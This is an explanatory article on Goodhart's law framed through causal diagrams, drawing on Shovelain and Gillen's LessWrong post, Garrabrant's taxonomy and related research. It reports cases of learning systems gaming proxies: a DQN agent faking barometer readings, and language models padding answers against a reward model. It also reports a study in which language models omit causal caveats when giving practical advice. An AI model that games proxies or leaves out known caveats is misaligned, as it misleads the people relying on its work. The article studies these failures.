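# Goodhart's law as causal diagrams: Shovelain and Gillen's analysis

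## Goodhart's law, causal diagrams and the origin of the post

Goodhart's law is that a statistical link between a measure and a goal tends to weaken once somebody optimises the measure. *Goodhart's Law*, a topic page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory. Planners graded the factory on the number of shoes it made, and it began making a great many tiny shoes. The count had been a fair guide to productivity until the managers had a reason to raise only the count.

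On 11 April 2022 Justin Shovelain and Jeremy Gillen published "Goodhart's Law Causal Diagrams" on the same forum. They propose that, before optimising anything, people draw a diagram of causes and effects that includes both the thing they want and the measure they have. The diagram shows whether the measure causes the thing wanted, results from it, shares a cause with it, or has no causal connection with it. As a slogan, Goodhart's law warns against every measure equally, but someone who runs a school or a water company has to use some measure. A diagram may help that person work out in advance which measures will remain reliable under which actions.

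Shovelain and Gillen had AI alignment in mind, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Designers who cannot specify exactly what people want give the system an approximate objective. The system may then pursue its own proxy for that objective, such as money. Both the objective and the proxy are measures under heavy optimisation. Most of the post's examples come from ordinary life, though, and its reasoning does not depend on AI.

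### Goodhart's remark and its translation

Goodhart's law comes from a paper on British monetary policy that Charles Goodhart wrote while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. In the paper, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975, he wrote: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, *Lifetime achievement*, traces the more familiar version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

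Goodhart describes the law's origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a more manageable intermediate target. They chose monetary aggregates, which are different measures of the money in an economy. Each country targeted the aggregate that had had the steadiest relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975, many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen. He meant the "law" as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he remarks that people know him better for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

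Shovelain and Gillen make Goodhart's offhand remark precise enough to reason with. They interpret "observed statistical regularity" as the observable result of causal relations among several variables. The target is what the optimiser wants, the proxy is what it measures and tries to increase instead, and the action variables are those it controls directly. "Pressure for control purposes" then means that somebody tries to maximise the proxy by changing the action variables, and "collapse" means that doing so usually changes the relation between proxy and target in some way. In Goodhart's own case, the target was low inflation, the proxy was the chosen monetary aggregate, and the action variables were whatever the central bank could set for itself, such as its lending rate.

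Strathern uses "target" to mean the measure that people have begun to aim at. In their LessWrong post, Shovelain and Gillen call that measure the proxy and use "target" in the opposite sense, to mean what the measure was standing in for.

### Causal diagrams

Correlation has no direction. If tall people tend to be good at basketball, then good basketball players tend to be tall, and the correlation alone doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed one of the two. A causal diagram shows which variable affects the other. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi also name causality as a central question in efforts to formalise the law.

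Each node in such a diagram is a variable, something that can take different values, such as a person's height or a country's inflation rate. An arrow from one node to another means that the first, called the parent, causally influences the second, called the child. A node with arrows to two others is their common cause, and its two children will usually correlate even if neither affects the other.

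Following the arrows in a causal diagram never leads back to the starting point. Real life is full of loops, such as when a winning team attracts better players and then wins more. A diagram can represent these loops by giving every variable a separate node for each date, so that winning this year leads to better recruits next year and more wins the year after.

Shovelain and Gillen leave the idea of causation to intuition. In the 2025 sequel, *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, Mateusz formalizes it by making each variable's value a function of its parents' values and one random term that belongs to that variable alone.

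Take a basketball coach who wants able players and owns a tape measure. Let $H$ be a player's bodily height, $S$ the thickness of the player's soles, $M$ the height that the coach reads off the tape, and $V$ the player's ability. Bodily height helps ability by some positive factor $a$, and everything else that matters, from training to eyesight, goes into a term $T$ that has nothing to do with height or shoes:

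$$M = H + S + \text{error}, \qquad V = aH + T.$$

The measurement is the proxy $M$, and the ability is the target $V$. They correlate because bodily height is a common cause of both, although no arrow runs between them. Soles have an arrow to the measurement but none to the ability.

### Selection and intervention

Suppose the coach measures two hundred students and takes the tallest fifteen. This is selection, which means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value without changing any of them. As long as everyone wears ordinary shoes, students with a high $M$ mostly have a high $H$, and they tend to have more ability too.

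Now suppose the coach keeps the old team and buys every player high heels. This is an intervention, because the coach sets $S$ directly, and whatever used to determine it, such as the players' taste in shoes, no longer affects it. Every measurement goes up by ten centimetres, but bodily height doesn't change, and under the equations above neither does ability. The forum reader who thought up the high-heeled team added that its players would be slower and would injure their feet, so a more accurate diagram would have another arrow, from soles to ability, with a harmful effect.

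The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation makes the difference exact. Write $M = m$ for finding a player who measures $m$, and $do(M = m)$ for making the measurement come out at $m$, say by writing the number on the form. The expected ability is then

$$E[V \mid M = m] = a\,E[H \mid M = m] + E[T]$$

for the player the coach finds, and

$$E[V \mid do(M = m)] = a\,E[H] + E[T]$$

for the player whose form the coach fills in. The first expression rises with $m$, because high readings come mostly from tall people. The second has no $m$ in it. A number that the coach invented carries no news about the player.

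So a proxy that works well for choosing people can be useless for improving them. Selecting by a proxy can also go wrong, and most of the older work on classifying Goodhart's law is about how those failures differ from the one in the high-heels example.

### The four variants

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, posted on LessWrong on 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named four mechanisms by which proxies fail. David Manheim then helped him write the taxonomy up as a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which Garrabrant announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2018). The paper gave the mechanisms simple formal models and divided some of them further.

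Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the target plus a random error, choosing the highest proxy value selects partly for a high target and partly for a lucky error, so the target comes out lower than the proxy suggested. If true ability and luck in a trial game follow bell curves of equal width, a player who scores twenty points above average is, in expectation, only ten points better than average. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. The best player at the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a team that drafts on height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Correcting the estimate does not remove the gap between proxy and target, which exists for any inexact measure. But if noise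 is the only problem, the candidate with the highest proxy value is still the best bet.

That stops being true in extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where nobody has observed its relation to the target. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), was so tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, so it would have been wrong to predict his basketball ability by extrapolating from players of ordinary height.

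Garrabrant also gives a geometric example. The proxy and target are correlated quantities with bell-shaped distributions, but only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. If you draw a few points at random, the one with the highest proxy value will tend to have a high target value too. If you draw enough points, the one with the highest proxy value will be at the far edge of the circle in the proxy's direction, where the target value is only average, so after some number of draws, more searching makes the result worse.

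In causal Goodhart, the high-heels case, the proxy and target correlate, but not because the proxy causes the target, so intervening on the proxy may not change the target. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant give a more realistic example, in which building enough windmills in one area alters the wind speeds that the builders relied on when planning them. Causal Goodhart does not occur under pure selection, and Garrabrant uses this to distinguish it from the other three types. Someone who picks the algorithm with the best score on a set of test inputs need not worry about it, because the choice does not affect how the algorithm performs.

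Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals. Once teams draft players by height, hopeful players lie about theirs. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The second agent can cause the failure through any of the other three mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing the proxy to extremes or tampering with causes.

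Garrabrant thinks the adversarial variant is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and Goodhart's own account is mostly consistent with this. Goodhart writes that a new method of control gives people a reason to change their behaviour, and that the authorities may also manipulate things to claim success. But part of what he noticed in 1975 could be regressional Goodhart, caused by how the proxy was chosen. The central banks had picked the aggregates with the steadiest records. Some of that steadiness was probably luck that would not have lasted, so the chosen aggregates would have tended to fall short of their records more than the others, even if nobody had reacted to the targets. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed.

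### The history of the post

In late 2019 somebody gave a talk on this taxonomy at the EA Hotel, a guesthouse in Blackpool, England, for people working on effective altruism projects. The talk gave Shovelain, a co-founder of the research organisation Convergence Analysis, the idea that causal diagrams would express parts of the taxonomy more clearly.

Nothing appeared for more than two years. On 1 April 2022 LessWrong announced that it was replacing karma, the points that posts earn from readers' votes, with "Good Heart Tokens" worth a dollar each. Shovelain posted the essay "How Money Fails to Track Value" the next day, and the diagrams followed nine days later. He describes them as a product of "Good Heart Week". The core ideas were Shovelain's, and Gillen was the primary writer.

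Manheim soon commented that the opening part of the post looked very similar to the causal diagrams in the 2018 paper. Shovelain replied that he had found the paper only a couple of weeks earlier, while preparing to write. Both works drew independently on Garrabrant's taxonomy, and Shovelain planned to explain properly how they relate in the next instalment.

That instalment never came. The post had promised two more, on actions that change the causal structure and on what happens when an imperfect understanding of it generalises badly. When a reader later asked about them, Gillen answered that Shovelain knew roughly what they would contain. Gillen had started writing, but felt unable to explain ideas he did not understand well enough, lost motivation and then became too busy. He offered the reader the notes. LessWrong lists two later posts by Gillen on Goodhart problems, from January 2023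 and January 2025.

Convergence Analysis published a successor on 25 March 2025, which credits the ideas to Justin and the writing to Mateusz, by first name only. It offers the complete classification that the first post had promised, and sorts Goodhart failures by what the optimiser got wrong about the causal diagram. LessWrong's topic page shows 35 points for each post, compared with 237 for Garrabrant's taxonomy.

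## Where a proxy can stand relative to the target

Shovelain and Gillen's first diagram has the target in the middle and four proxies around it. All four correlate with the target, so you could not tell them apart from the correlations alone. A parent proxy has an arrow into the target, and a child proxy has an arrow from it. A sibling proxy shares a cause with the target, but no arrow runs between them. A disconnected proxy correlates with the target without any causal link. The positions matter because the effects of an action travel only along the arrows.

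### Child and sibling proxies

A water company that wants clean water tests samples for a short list of common contaminants. Water quality affects the test result, so the result is a child of the target. This is a good position for a measure. In the 2025 sequel, Mateusz also requires the intervention to be upstream of the target and the measure downstream of it. If every path from the company's actions to the test result runs through water quality, then, luck aside, the results can improve only when water quality improves.

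The test fails when the water contains something that nobody tests for. Shovelain and Gillen add that a company that also controls the list of chemicals to test for will choose unlikely and irrelevant ones. The choice of list is then a second parent of the test result, but it has no effect on the water.

The company could also cheat less openly, by installing filters that remove only the listed chemicals. In a more detailed diagram, with a node for each contaminant, the listed contaminants affect both the test and the water quality, while the unlisted ones affect only the quality. The test is a sibling of water quality in this diagram, so whether a proxy counts as a child depends partly on how detailed the diagram is.

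The post's example of a sibling is a hiring test. Skill helps people pass the test and do the job well, but passing doesn't itself make anyone better at the job. The test stops working if the questions leak, because people can then pass by knowing them in advance.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let $S$ be an applicant's skill, $V$ the applicant's later performance, $P$ the test score and $K$ the points gained from knowing the questions in advance:

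$$V = S + e_V, \qquad P = S + K + e_P.$$

Skill and the two noise terms $e_V$ and $e_P$ are independent, with bell-shaped distributions, mean 0 and variance 1. If nobody has seen the questions, $K = 0$, and score and performance each have a variance of 2. Half of that variance comes from skill, which they share, so their correlation is 0.50. An employer who wants a new hire with a score of 2 can get one in several ways.

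| What the employer does | Expected performance |
|---|---|
| Selects an applicant who scored 2 | 1 |
| Trains an average applicant, which adds 2 to skill | 2 |
| Leaks questions to an average applicant, which adds 2 to the score | 0 |

Selection raises performance by half as much as it raises the score because, on average, half of a high score is luck. Training acts on skill, which affects both the score and performance, so both rise by the full amount. The leak acts only on the score. The proxy is a sibling of the target in every row, so whether it fails depends on where the action enters the diagram as well as on the proxy's position.

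The correlation doesn't reliably reveal this kind of failure. Suppose half of the applicants, regardless of skill, have seen the questions and gain 2 points, which gives $K$ a variance of 1. The correlation falls only to 0.41, but the expected performance of an applicant with a score of 2 falls from 1 to 0.27, because most people with that score have seen the questions. If every applicant has seen the questions and gains 2 points, the correlation stays at 0.50. The employer can still rank applicants by their scores, but would be wrong to conclude from their higher scores that this year's applicants are better than last year's.

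In their own causal account of Goodhart's law, Majka and colleagues treat a shared cause, or confounding factor, as the classic case. They add a new structure, "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each involves a true goal, a proxy, the variables that a machine-learning model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. They conclude that if a model learns without accounting for the causal structure, its proxy can end up misaligned with the true goal.

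### Parent proxies and what they leave out

Money is the post's example of a parent proxy, since having more of it tends to make a person happier. Pursuing money works for a while, but then its effect levels off, and a person who keeps pursuing it gives up free time and good relationships, which are also parents of happiness.

The levelling off does no harm by itself. If extra money cost nothing, the worst it could be is useless. The harm comes from what the person gives up to get it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody has 16 waking hours a day and works $h$ of them. Money equals $h$, free time equals $16 - h$, and

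$$\text{happiness} = \sqrt{h} + \sqrt{16 - h}.$$

Happiness is 4.87 with one hour of work and peaks at 5.66 with eight. Money is highest with 16 hours of work, but happiness is then 4, lower than with one hour. A researcher who surveyed only people working between one and eight hours would find that the richer ones were always happier, and might therefore advise everyone to work 16 hours.

As with the hiring test, the result depends largely on the action. Working longer raises happiness along one path, through money, and lowers it along another, through free time. A gift of money acts only along the first path. If somebody who works eight hours receives another 8 units of money as a gift, their happiness rises from 5.66 to 6.83.

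Money is a partial proxy here because it covers only some of the things that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth works out when maximising a partial proxy does harm, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as amounts of money and free time. The target may depend on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.

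Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so it can't have been at its maximum.

This need not be bad, since the omitted features might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical condition under which they thought harm must follow, but Neth objects that it guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall low enough. It also excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

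- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best for the target, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches a best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

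Neth's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, which might be happiness and beauty. The target is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the possible states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0.$$

The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to $y = 0$ and $x = \log_2 19$, for a total of about 4.25. With the same proxy and the same limits, whether this does good or harm depends on the starting point. It is a small improvement for someone who starts with 2 of each feature, a total of 4, but a large loss for someone who starts with 3 of each, a total of 6. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the second.

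Even the first person would have done better to stop early. Raising $x$ as far as possible without reducing $y$ gives $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, for a total of 6. Raising $x$ by the last quarter of a point then reduces $y$ to 0.

In the working-hours example, Actual Balance holds for everyone who has both some work and some free time, because their happiness is already above 4. For them, maximising money always ends badly. Neth's result covers only where maximisation ends, though, not how soon things begin to get worse. It also requires judging whether losing an omitted feature entirely would be worse, in terms of the target, than the present state. People can often judge this without a formula for the target. For instance, an academic department that counts publications can be fairly sure that a flood of worthless papers would be worse than what it publishes now.

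### Disconnected and faraway proxies

Over roughly the last 200 years, the number of pirates has fallen while the world's average temperature has risen. Shovelain and Gillen imagine somebody who mistakes this correlation for causation and tries to fight climate change by increasing the number of pirates. No arrow runs from pirates to temperature, so adding pirates would not lower the temperature. Arguably the two are distant siblings, if industrialisation both warmed the planet and built the navies that suppressed piracy, but adding pirates would still have no effect.

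The post gives two explanations for such mistakes. One is p-hacking, which means trying many comparisons and keeping the ones that look statistically significant. The other is forgetting how unlikely it is, before looking at any data, that two given variables are causally connected.

Both problems appear in the post's "far away" proxy. A government wants to improve the economy by maximising GDP. It takes a large dataset about countries, finds every variable that it controls and that correlates with growth, and optimises all of them. One is the number of amusement parks. The diagram has a dotted line from parks to growth because the connection is unknown and may be complicated or absent. Parks may contribute to growth by employing people and attracting tourists, or growing countries may simply build more parks. The proxy fails because the government doesn't know what its action will change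 on the way to the target, or whether it will affect the target at all.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 variables, of which 10 affect growth, and the correlation test gives a false alarm for 5% of the rest. The government will find about 50 spurious variables. Even if it also finds all 10 real ones, only about one in six of the variables it finds will affect growth.

A useless proxy can also do harm if it competes with the target for resources. Neth points out that the theorem about omitted features still applies when the proxy measures something that isn't part of the target. If the money for pirates comes out of the budget for wind farms, maximising the number of pirates leaves no money for wind farms.

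People who ask an AI system for advice may not hear about the problem. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, descriptions of correlations between companies' use of AI and their results. None contained enough evidence for a causal claim. Depending on the model, the models withheld causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the request had an academic framing, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when it was for practical advice.

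Okumura then asked the models that had given practical advice to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships". They became cautious again in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently identify the problem, but usually didn't mention it when someone wanted a recommendation. All six scenarios were about organisations adopting AI, so the exact rates may not apply to other subjects.

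### Adding time to the diagram

The four-proxy diagram simplifies a larger one, in which every variable has a separate node for each moment. Shovelain and Gillen borrow the physics term "lightcone" for all the earlier variables that could have influenced a node and all the later ones that it could influence. An action can affect only later variables, so the target must lie in the future. It is usually a sum over time, such as a person's happiness over the coming years.

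Some proxies change position when the target is limited to what an action can still improve. This morning's water test is a child of this morning's water quality, but the company can now improve only tomorrow's water. The test and tomorrow's water quality are siblings, because the state of the pipes and the reservoir this morning affects both. The company can use the result to decide what to do, but it needs a new test to find out whether its action worked. Altering the old result has no effect on tomorrow's water.

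Adding dates to the variables also shows where a proxy stands when the proxy and the target affect each other. If money makes people happier and happier people earn more, this year's money is a parent of next year's happiness and a child of last year's happiness.

### Learning systems that act on a sibling

A machine can make the same mistake as an employer who leaks the questions. Hal Ashton tested this in a small simulated world in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. Air pressure affects both the barometer in the house and the weather in the next period, so the two are siblings. The dog can go out with or without a coat, wait, or press a button that makes the barometer read high in the next period. The button has no effect on the pressure.

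Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. Going out with a coat earns 4 points in rain and loses 8 in sunshine. Each period spent waiting or pressing loses 1 point. The barometer matches the pressure 90% of the time, and the weather follows the pressure equally often. In the first experiment, high and low pressure are equally likely in each period, whatever came before. When the pressure is hidden, the best strategy is to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat.

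Ashton tested DQN and A2C, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Each trained ten times with the pressure visible and ten times with it hidden. With the pressure visible, DQN did slightly better, averaging 5.39 points against A2C's 4.80. With the pressure hidden, all ten DQN runs learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. All ten A2C runs learned to wait and averaged 4.15.

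The odds account for these scores. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After a press, the chance is 50%, so going out earns nothing on average, and the dog has already lost a point for pressing. Half of the DQN dogs' walks begin with a genuine high reading and half with a press, so they average about 2.06. Dogs that wait for a genuine high reading average about 4.12.

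Ashton hypothesizes that DQN's memory caused the mistake. The algorithm stored its experiences and learned from them in mixed batches, without a record of whether the dog had just pressed the button. Good walks after genuine high readings therefore made every high reading look valuable, and pressing the button was the surest way to get one. A2C learned only from experience with its current strategy, so once the dog began pressing the button, it would soon learn that high readings no longer meant sunshine.

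When Ashton made the pressure tend to persist from one period to the next, the hidden-pressure results followed the same pattern, with 0.87 points for DQN and 3.58 for A2C. Ashton concedes that letting the algorithms see previous actions might solve the problem, and that A2C could have succeeded only because of chance features of this particular world. The experiment shows that a learner can be misled by a sibling proxy even when it is free to experiment.

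*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests far more capable systems. The researchers gave language models a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. The model had 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. The controls had realistic names but random causal roles, so the model couldn't rely on general knowledge. The model saw a reported outcome, but the researchers graded its fix on a true objective it never saw. A fix counted as working if it achieved at least 90% of the best available improvement.

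In the researchers' "surrogate trap" worlds, one control raises the reported outcome without affecting the true objective, just as leaked questions raise a test score. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 78% of these runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each did in 72%. The Opus figure comes from 60 worlds, but the other two come from only six worlds with three runs each, so the difference means little. Some failures may not have involved the trap, because a model could also choose the right control and set it to the wrong level.

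If they can experiment, current models are fairly good at avoiding a proxy that somebody can raise directly. They did somewhat worse, at 53% to 61%, when a variable correlated with the outcome only through a hidden common cause. Experimenting seems to matter more than sophistication. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested the top three fixed 51% of the worlds in the main comparison, almost as many as the best model's 53%.

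The models did much worse when the output had dropped for two independent reasons and the fix had to address both. The three models succeeded between 0% and 6% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found that models rarely recommended a fix for both causes. This resembles the problem with money and happiness, where attending to only one parent of the target is not enough.

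## How the diagrams relate to the four variants of Goodhart's law

Shovelain and Gillen do not match their four proxy positions to Garrabrant's four variants. In the comments, Shovelain called the relationship between the diagrams and the taxonomy "complex" and said he would explain it in a later instalment, which never appeared.

After Manheim pointed out how similar Shovelain's diagrams looked to those in the 2018 paper, Shovelain explained how he thought they differed. His diagrams describe how a proxy relates to its target and how people can mistake one such relation for another, whereas he read the paper's diagrams as describing how an action breaks the relation. He considered his own more fundamental. His description fits some of the paper's diagrams, but others are about the kind of mistaken relation that he thought set his own apart.

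### The causal graphs in the 2018 paper

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three cases of causal Goodhart, and in each graph they shade the variable that the optimiser sets.

In a shared-cause intervention, the optimiser sets a common cause of the proxy and the target. Suppose students' scores on two tests correlate, and a teacher trains the students in general test-taking skills. The students now differ less in those skills, so the remaining differences in their scores come mostly from other things, and the scores correlate less. The same would happen in the earlier hiring example, where test score and job performance have a correlation of 0.50. If training reduces the variance in skill to a quarter of what it was, the correlation falls to 0.20, and if everybody ends up equally skilled, it falls to zero.

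Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because they define one as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and target. They grant that the outcome need not be worse. If the training raised everybody's skill, scores and performance both went up, and the employer lost only a way of telling applicants apart. The training then succeeds by a different standard, proposed in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, that improvements in the proxy continue to match improvements in the target.

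In an intermediary intervention, the optimiser sets a variable that lies on the causal path from the target to the proxy. A water company could do this by purifying each sample on its way to the laboratory. The test results would improve while the water supply stayed the same, and the results would no longer carry any information about the supply.

Metric manipulation, such as a teacher changing the grades, is simpler still. Manheim and Garrabrant say that how the proxy and target were related doesn't matter here. But they also assume that setting the proxy affects nothing else, which rules out parent proxies (proxies that cause the target). Money is a parent proxy for happiness, for example, because giving people money affects their happiness.

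The paper's other graphs show an optimiser with the wrong diagram in mind, such as one who believes that the proxy causes the target when the two only share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant claim that if this optimiser only selects, the mistake can lead to regressional or extremal failures but not to causal ones. Selection doesn't change any of the causes, so it doesn't break any causal relation. An employer who thinks that passing a test makes people good at their jobs will still hire fairly well, because high scorers tend to be skilled.

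The score does not help the employer choose if all the applicants are equally skilled, perhaps because they all hold the same demanding qualification. Within that group, score and performance are unrelated, and the top scorer is just the luckiest applicant. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to extremal Goodhart, since score and performance are related in the general population but not among these applicants.

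They also consider an optimiser who overlooks an additional cause of the proxy, such as leaked test questions. If half the applicants happen to have seen the questions and the employer picks high scorers, the leak acts as extra noise and makes the regressional effect worse. If somebody gives an applicant the questions to raise the score, the failure is causal. Both failures involve the same arrow, from knowing the questions to the score.

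### Matching positions to variants

Neither pair of authors compared the positions with the variants one by one. The table below, inferred from their definitions, gives the likely failure when somebody selects by the proxy and when somebody raises the proxy directly.

| Position of the proxy | Selecting by it | Raising it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Child of the target | Regressional | Causal |
| Sibling of the target | Regressional | Causal |
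| Parent of the target | Regressional, and extremal at very high values | Helps at first, then often extremal |
| Disconnected, with a chance correlation | No benefit at all | No benefit at all |

Child and sibling proxies have identical entries, although the difference between them matters in practice. Better equipment might improve employees' work without affecting their scores on a hiring test, which is a sibling of performance. The improvement would, however, affect a child of performance, such as the number of customer complaints.

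Raising a parent proxy does affect the target, but the proxy fails when that effect changes at high values. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. In one, the optimiser has learned too simple a relation. A straight line may describe money and happiness well enough among people of ordinary income, but not among the very rich. In the other, the relation itself changes beyond some point. Wind speed increases with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up.

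Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton also connect extremal failure with what a proxy leaves out. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they optimised language models against a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. As optimisation continued, the true quality of the answers, as measured by a separate "gold" model, rose and then fell. They expect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the fall, and they compare it to the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which Neth analyses.

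The working-hours example fits two variants. Somebody who has only seen people work up to eight hours and then works sixteen goes outside the observed range, which is extremal Goodhart. If that person also overlooked the arrow from working hours to free time, the mistake is causal Goodhart as well.

Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely than Garrabrant does. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length. They write that selecting answers by its scores then gives longer answers that are no better. Under Garrabrant's definition, this should not happen if somebody only chooses among existing answers, because the long ones will still be more informative on average. It happens when a model learns to pad its answers, which makes them longer but no more informative. Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation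 of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look similar in their experiments.

Chance correlations fit none of the variants well. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem disappears when you only select among cases, without intervening. If industrialisation is a distant common cause of both pirate numbers and temperature, the problem does disappear, since choosing a century with many pirates is a reasonable way to find a cooler climate. If the correlation is a fluke, the problem remains, because a future year with many pirates is no more likely to be cool than any other year.

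A fluke most closely matches regressional Goodhart when somebody chooses the proxy, as may have happened with the central banks' monetary aggregates. If a government compares 1,000 variables with growth in 50 countries, and none of them has any real connection to growth, the strongest correlation will still typically be about 0.46. That correlation will tend to vanish in new data.

Adversarial Goodhart does not fit in the table because it concerns who acts. The LessWrong post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that Garrabrant defines this variant in terms of agents and at least some of the others in terms of statistics. Manheim replied there that every failure involving several agents can also occur with a single agent, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

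Shovelain and Gillen say they have mostly not discussed adversarial situations yet, but their example of a leaked hiring test is already adversarial if applicants obtain the questions to get the job. It closely matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The employer rewards high scores, and applicants find that they can raise their scores by seeing the questions in advance. This cause of high scores used to be constant because nobody had seen the questions.

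An adversary can also succeed without changing any causes. Suppose a recruitment agency wants its friends hired and knows that the employer favours applicants who interview well. The agency puts forward friends who interview well and strangers who interview badly. The employer then hires the friends, although nobody has changed the applicants. Manheim and Garrabrant give a mathematical version, in which the agent's measure looks useless for its own goal until the other side makes its selection.

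### The 2025 typology

The 2022 diagrams can't represent an extremal failure on their own. For example, an arrow from money to happiness doesn't show that the effect levels off. The 2025 sequel adds this information. In it, Mateusz starts with the chain from action to target to proxy and asks which aspect of the causal diagram the optimiser got wrong.

- **Structure:** the optimiser is wrong about which variables or arrows exist. Researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and developed drugs to remove them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help.
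- **Function:** the arrow exists, but the optimiser is wrong about its effect. Parents used to hear that they should keep small children away from allergens. This had the opposite of the intended effect, because the immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe.
- **Randomness:** the optimiser is wrong about the distribution of the random terms. A planner who underestimates how often extremely severe accidents happen will not prepare for them adequately.

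Mateusz puts the three in this order because it's hard to get a later one right without the earlier ones. For example, nobody can estimate an arrow's effect without knowing that the arrow exists.

Some of Mateusz's other examples have little to do with Goodhart's law. For example, astronomers before Kepler made an error of function when they believed that planets moved in circles at constant speed, but they were not optimising anything. One reader asked for real data more closely related to the law, such as new language models improving on benchmarks published before their training but not on later ones.

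Each error can also occur for one of three reasons. In a learning failure, the diagram was already wrong when the optimiser learned it. In a transfer failure, the diagram was right at the time but has become outdated. In a non-interference failure, it would have remained right if the optimiser had not acted. The hiring test's questions might already have been circulating when the employer checked that scores predicted performance, they might have leaked later for unrelated reasons, or people might have begun looking for them because the employer started hiring by score.

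Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, an action can't break a correct causal diagram, because the diagram already covers what happens when somebody sets a variable. If an action seems to break the diagram, the diagram was missing something. In the hiring case, a complete diagram would include an arrow from the employer's use of the test to applicants' efforts to get the questions.

Mateusz then fits Garrabrant's variants into the scheme. Causal Goodhart is an error of structure, such as acting on something that doesn't affect the target. Extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error of function. Adversarial Goodhart is a transfer failure, because the environment differs between learning and acting. Garrabrant's description would fit non-interference at least as well, since he says that optimising the proxy gives adversaries their incentive. Mateusz takes regressional Goodhart to occur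 when the action affects the proxy directly as well as through the target. No variant is left for errors of randomness, although regressional Goodhart might seem the obvious candidate.

### Whether every failure is a mistake

Mateusz's main principle is that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how the action, target and proxy are causally related. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that causal Goodhart can occur without uncertainty or misunderstanding, because the optimiser's own action produces the effect.

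Manheim contradicted this in the same year in a companion essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, where he writes that causal Goodhart is "always a mistake of understanding". In his example, somebody makes such a mistake by removing a bird that eats crops without considering that the bird also eats other pests.

The windmill example can go either way. Suppose that wind measurements at an empty site suggest an output of 10 units per windmill, but every windmill slows the wind for all of them, so that $n$ windmills produce $10 - n$ units each. The total is

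$$n(10 - n),$$

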